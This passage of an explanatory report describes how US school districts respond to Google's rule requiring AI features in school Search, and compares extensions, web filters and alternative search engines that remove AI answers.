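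Bossert's argument supports teaching students about AI, which does not require an AI answer on every search page. A teacher could show a class how to check an AI Overview, then ask the students to research their next assignment without one. Los Angeles lets students learn about AI but forbids them to use it for assignments. A district that agrees with Bossert might still want to turn off AI answers while keeping Search, an option Google does not offer.

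Hank Thiele, a superintendent in Illinois, likes both Google and AI but dislikes the rule. He has worked with Google for almost two decades, and his high school district is deciding how to use AI. He told NPR that Google had always been a great partner, but that its "AI or nothing" approach had not been well received and the rule "may have caused a lot of damage" to schools' trust in the company. He thought Google would listen to feedback and should simply have admitted a mistake.

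None of these administrators publicly committed to turning Search on under the new terms. They had little reason to in November, because Google was still promising further details. Many districts that are content with AI may never announce a decision, since they can keep Search by changing a setting. News coverage therefore probably makes opposition look more widespread than it is.

### How many districts have acted

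Merod's article describes growing pushback from district leaders and policymakers. The table separates the named districts that have changed what students see in Google Search from those that have only complained, asked questions or made plans.

| District | Response to AI in Google Search | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Removed AI Overviews for most students | By 16 November |
| New York City | Turned off AI features through a workaround | Announced 3 December |
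| Fairfax County, Virginia | Built a plug-in to hide the AI summaries | Before the rule |
| Three Village, New York | Used a separate tool to disable AI; now reviewing Google's terms | Before the rule |
| Chicago | Looking for a way to hide AI Overviews | Statement reported 12 November |
| South Huntington, New York | Asked for more control for teachers | Reported 17 November |
| Oyster Bay-East Norwich, New York | Waiting for more information | Reported 17 November |

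Los Angeles and New York are the only districts known to have taken new action on Search since the announcement. They are two of about 13,000 American districts, but their moratoriums cover nearly a million students. Pushback is therefore growing among the largest districts, but too little is known about the others to say whether it is growing there.

Other districts have restricted AI but taken no new action on Search. In October, Frederick County's school board voted 6–1 to restrict students' use of AI in every grade, TechSpot reports. Only weeks earlier, it had allowed older students to try Gemini with a teacher's permission. Board members complained that parents had received too little warning and that teachers could not disable the tool on students' devices. The vote came before Google's rule, so it is evidence of wider concern about AI in schools, not of a reaction to the rule. NPR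 also lists Seattle among the districts that had recently agreed to ban AI in classrooms.

The table probably omits many districts that already hide some of Google's AI. Amanda Kordeliski, president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive in August that many of her colleagues around the country had blocked students from chatting with Google's AI summaries. She did not say how many, and blocking the chat does not necessarily remove the summary. Kordeliski directs libraries and instructional technology for the schools in Norman, Oklahoma, where she found that inaccurate summaries made more work for students, who had to find the mistakes.

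DuckDuckGo spokesperson Kamyl Bazbaz told Mongelli that "an influx of administrators" had asked about switching to the company's search engine. The company gave no figure and does not track how many users have installed its product. It also benefits from the impression that schools are leaving Google, and an inquiry does not commit a district to switching.

The Associated Press reported that districts were considering "dropping Google products entirely," which goes further than this evidence supports. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago have tried to keep Google Search without AI. The alternatives New York and Chicago have described are other search engines. None of the three has announced plans to replace its Chromebooks or Google Classroom.

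### Google's position in early December

Google did not reverse the rule in the month after announcing it. When the Chicago protesters gathered, a spokesperson said the company was improving Search for classrooms and testing Guided Learning. When NPR asked about its motives, Google pointed to its original announcement and did not answer further questions.

Tracy Pizzo, who worked at Google for more than a decade and left in 2022, gave NPR a legal explanation for Google's refusal to let schools turn off AI in Search. Pizzo argued that an off switch for schools would be "evidence that they can be separated" and would undermine Google's recent court victories over Chegg and Penske Media. The antitrust experts NPR consulted were not entirely convinced but did not dismiss the idea.

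Pizzo's theory is plausible because a switch that thousands of schools used would be evidence of separate demand, which Judge Mehta looks for when he decides whether two products are separate. But he ruled for Google even though it already offered the "Web" filter. Pizzo also left Google four years before it made the decision, so her theory is an informed guess about the company's reasons.

Google was still in talks with New York on 3 December. Neither side had announced a compromise by 6 December, and Google still planned to withdraw Search in the new year from schools that refused its AI.

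## Removing AI from Google Search or replacing the search engine

A district that bans generative AI can try to get around Google's condition by hiding the AI in Search or by using another search engine. Fairfax County was already hiding it before November. Changing the search engine is technically easy. Jack Kelanic, the chief information officer in Los Angeles, told the school board's AI committee that his district could do it "literally overnight," Ortutay and colleagues report. Keeping the AI out reliably and finding a replacement that suits children are harder.

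### How Fairfax County hides AI Overviews

Fairfax County's plug-in is a browser extension, a small program that can change web pages as they load. Rubin reports that it hides AI-generated answers in students' search results. On 16 July, the county's school board barred elementary students from using generative AI, with a few narrow exceptions, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices* (2026). Without the plug-in, an elementary student could arguably break that rule by reading the AI-generated answer at the top of a Google search.

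Niles Community Schools in Michigan built a similar tool and, unlike Fairfax, made it public. Jim Tyler, the district's technology director, posted the free Chrome extension, Hide AI Overview, early in 2026. It removes AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves the ordinary results. Tyler's instructions explain how to install it across a district through Google's Admin console and how to stop students from turning it off. It is not known whether other districts use it.

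Extensions like these usually change the page after Google has sent it. They find the block of code containing the AI summary by its label or position, then apply a rule that stops the browser from displaying it. The Chrome Web Store's *Hide AI Overview*, which is unrelated to the extension of the same name from Niles, does this with "simple CSS rules". CSS is the language that controls how web pages look.

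If Google renames or moves the block, the rule no longer matches and the summary reappears. Tyler's instructions warn that Google changes its search page often. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported in January that follow-up questions under AI Overviews now led straight into AI Mode, and in May Google added the new follow-up box.

In *Safe Docs Not blocking AI Overview despite the setting being on*, Thavrani (2026) described what seems to be this kind of failure. In April, a school was using xFanatical Safe Doc, a commercial blocker, with its settings for both AI features turned on. It hid AI Mode, but students could still see AI Overviews. Jason Huang, the product's manager, found that the blocker worked in his test and suggested that Google might be releasing a new version of the page gradually. If so, a blocker can work in its maker's test and fail in a classroom on the same day. Huang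 also asked the school to check whether the setting had reached students' devices, so the cause may have been simpler.

The browser gives no warning when an extension stops working in this way. A large district can assign someone to check the search page regularly, but a district with one technician may learn of the failure only when a parent reports it.

### Blocking AI Mode by its address

AI Mode is easier to block because its pages have a recognisable address. In June 2026, the network equipment company Cisco published instructions for blocking it with its web filter. In its example, the address of an AI Mode search contains "udm=50". An administrator sets the filter to block addresses that match AI Mode's pattern and allow everything else from Google. A student who tries to open AI Mode then sees a notice that the page is blocked.

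The filter first has to decrypt the traffic between the student's device and Google. Otherwise, it can usually detect that the device is contacting Google but not which page the student is requesting. Decryption also lets the filter read students' searches, so students lose some privacy when a school controls AI this way. A filter that runs inside the browser can read the page's address without decrypting the traffic.

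Blocking a web address cannot remove AI Overviews, because they load on the same page as the links. It may also miss some uses of AI Mode. Cisco's example shows a search sent directly to AI Mode, not a question typed under an AI Overview. If Google answers that question without loading a new address, the filter cannot block the answer.

Another method is to send every search to Google's "Web" results, which show only links. A Firefox extension in Mozilla's add-on store does this and also hides any remaining AI panel. On Chromebooks, an administrator should be able to make the address bar open "Web" results by default. Using "Web" results is less likely to break than hiding the summary, because Google leaves the summary out of them. But a student who starts from Google's home page can still get the usual results, and the "Web" page may leave out useful panels, such as the box with crisis contacts.

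Some people have avoided AI Overviews by adding "-ai" to a query, but Google does not offer this as an official control and could stop it from working at any time. Schools would also have to rely on every child remembering to type it.

Kelanic said the Los Angeles school district had disabled AI Mode on students' devices at the start of the school year, while teachers and other staff kept access. AI Overviews did not disappear until November. This order makes technical sense, since a filter can block AI Mode by its address but has to change the results page to remove AI Overviews. The district has not named the tool it uses, apparently a third-party app, or said how it works.

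Other districts can now buy this kind of blocking. On 4 November, the day after Google announced its rule, the school web-filter company Securly announced that its filter blocks both AI Overviews and AI Mode. Its chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Rubin that the strength of the reaction to Google surprised her, because her industry had spent decades having to "hack all of these pieces" to make them suitable for schools.

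Like the moratoriums, these tools are much less effective for homework than for searches in class. On a home laptop, a student can usually get around an extension by switching to another profile or browser. A school's network filter stops working when a phone leaves the school's Wi-Fi, unless the school has installed software on the phone.

### What the workarounds show about Google's claim

The headline of TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) overstates what Los Angeles schools achieved by adding that they "did it anyway." The district removed the AI summary from students' screens but did not change how Google produces its results. If its tool works like the extensions, Google still writes and sends the summary, and the student's browser hides it.

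Fairfax County's students search every day with the summary hidden and still get useful links. AI is therefore not "deeply integrated" into Search if the phrase means that the links make no sense without the summary. To offer an AI-free version of Search, Google would still have to build the setting, test it and keep it working through later redesigns.

Google's "Web" results are better evidence than any extension because Google produces them itself. To make them a school setting, Google would have to apply them to whole groups of accounts, as the Admin console already does with other settings, and also block AI Mode.

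In November, hundreds of Google employees also signed a petition asking the company's leaders to let schools turn off the AI and keep Search. The signers complained that press coverage made Google look as if it was "punishing schools for not using AI." They presumably think such a setting is feasible, but the petition is not a technical assessment, and it is unclear how many of them work on Search.

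Rubin suggests that the question for districts may be who has to separate Search from AI, rather than whether anyone can. Districts and filtering companies do this now, and each has to repair its tool when Google changes the page. Google could do it once for every school and would know about each redesign in advance.

### Switching to another search engine

Some complaints about Google would remain even without the AI. Amanda Kordeliski, the Oklahoma library director, told K-12 Dive in August that some searches returned so many sponsored links that she had to go to the second or third page to find what she wanted. A district with the same complaint may prefer to switch search engines rather than get a better filter.

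DuckDuckGo, which promotes itself on privacy, was offering schools its search engine as an alternative to Google by 5 November, two days after Google's announcement, according to 1250 WHNZ's *DuckDuckGo Targets Schools Amid Google's AI Policy Shift* (2026).

DuckDuckGo's ordinary site also has AI features, including Search Assist, which writes answers to searches, and a chatbot called Duck.ai. Each user can turn these off in the settings, but a student could presumably turn them back on. A separate version, DuckDuckGo No-AI Search, suits schools better because it removes both features for everyone who uses it. It also filters AI-generated images out of image results by default. DuckDuckGo says it filters AI-generated content only "as best we can", and ordinary links can still lead to articles written by AI.

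The table compares DuckDuckGo's two versions with Google Search and an extension that hides its AI.

| | Google Search with an extension | DuckDuckGo's ordinary site | DuckDuckGo No-AI Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | Hidden while the extension works | On unless the user turns them off | Removed |
| Adult material | Administrators can enforce SafeSearch | Has a filter that schools can enforce | Has a filter; schools should test whether they can enforce it here |
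| Student privacy | Google can save searches to the school account if the service is on | No account needed; company says it does not track searches | Same as the ordinary site |
| Price | No separate charge for Search; some blockers cost money | Free, with advertising | Free, with advertising |
| Chromebooks | Administrator installs the extension | Administrator changes the default search engine | Administrator changes the default or installs DuckDuckGo's extension |

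Districts need to be most careful with the adult filter. DuckDuckGo has long offered schools a separate address that keeps its strictest filter on. No-AI Search uses a different address, so a district should check that it can lock the adult filter and remove the AI at the same time. It should also block the ordinary DuckDuckGo site and Duck.ai, or students could reach the AI by typing another address.

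DuckDuckGo's No-AI extension for Chrome makes the switch easier on Chromebooks. An administrator could install it for all students, but it only covers DuckDuckGo searches. If Google Search is still available, the administrator would also have to block it or keep hiding its AI.

Microsoft's Bing is the best-known alternative to Google, and schools can enforce its adult filter across their networks. But Bing also shows AI-generated answers, so a district that bans AI could switch to Bing and its students could still see them. Before switching, the district would need to confirm that an administrator can turn those answers off for every student. Ross advises districts to compare the alternatives' AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with school systems.

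Elementary schools could instead follow Common Sense Media's advice and rely on library databases. These would be much more restrictive for a high school student researching a recent local election, so a district might reasonably choose different tools for different grades.

Some evidence suggests that people outside schools also want search without AI. TechRepublic's *DuckDuckGo Makes AI-Free Search Easier To Set as Default* reports DuckDuckGo's own figures for 20 to 25 May, just after Google redesigned its search page. American installations of DuckDuckGo rose by an average of 18.1% from the previous week, and visits to its no-AI version rose by 22.7%. TechRepublic cautions that this shows greater interest, not a mass move away from Google. The percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how many users DuckDuckGo started with.

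Before Google's deadline, a district could test whether students can find what they need with another search engine. It could give two similar classes the same research task, one using Google's links and the other using DuckDuckGo's. Teachers could compare the sources students found and how long they took. The results would be a better guide than a search engine's popularity or how quickly technicians can change the default.

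### What depends on the new settings

A district can hide the AI in Google Search only if its students can still use Search. At present, they can search as if signed out and use an extension or filter to remove the AI. From early 2027, Google's rule will require the district to turn Search on and accept its AI features before trying to hide them.

It is not clear whether Google will allow this or whether existing tools will still work. If Google keeps the results page for school accounts much the same, an extension should still be able to hide the summary. If the page for schools has a new layout, developers will have to update their tools first. Fairfax County told Rubin that it was still reviewing Google's changes and what they might mean for its policy.

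Google has unusual power over these workarounds because it controls the search page, the Chrome browser and the Admin console through which Niles's extension can reach every student. It could make blocking harder without changing its written rule. There is no public evidence that it plans to, and schools could fairly see that as contradicting its promise of more control. Still, a district planning to rely on an extension should ask Google in writing whether it may use one.

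An extension written for the ordinary Search page may not recognise the tutor or AI Overviews in the Guided Learning version. A district might want to hide both, or keep the tutor and hide only AI Overviews. Schools in Google's pilot are best placed to test whether this works, because they can try their existing blockers on the new version before other districts have to choose.

Google has also not made clear what else students will lose when a school turns Search off. Under the old setting, students without Search could still open Google News and Google Finance. But they needed the "Search and Assistant" service to create a profile or a personal library in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, according to Google's help page. A high school that switches to DuckDuckGo may need to check whether students can still use Scholar for research papers.
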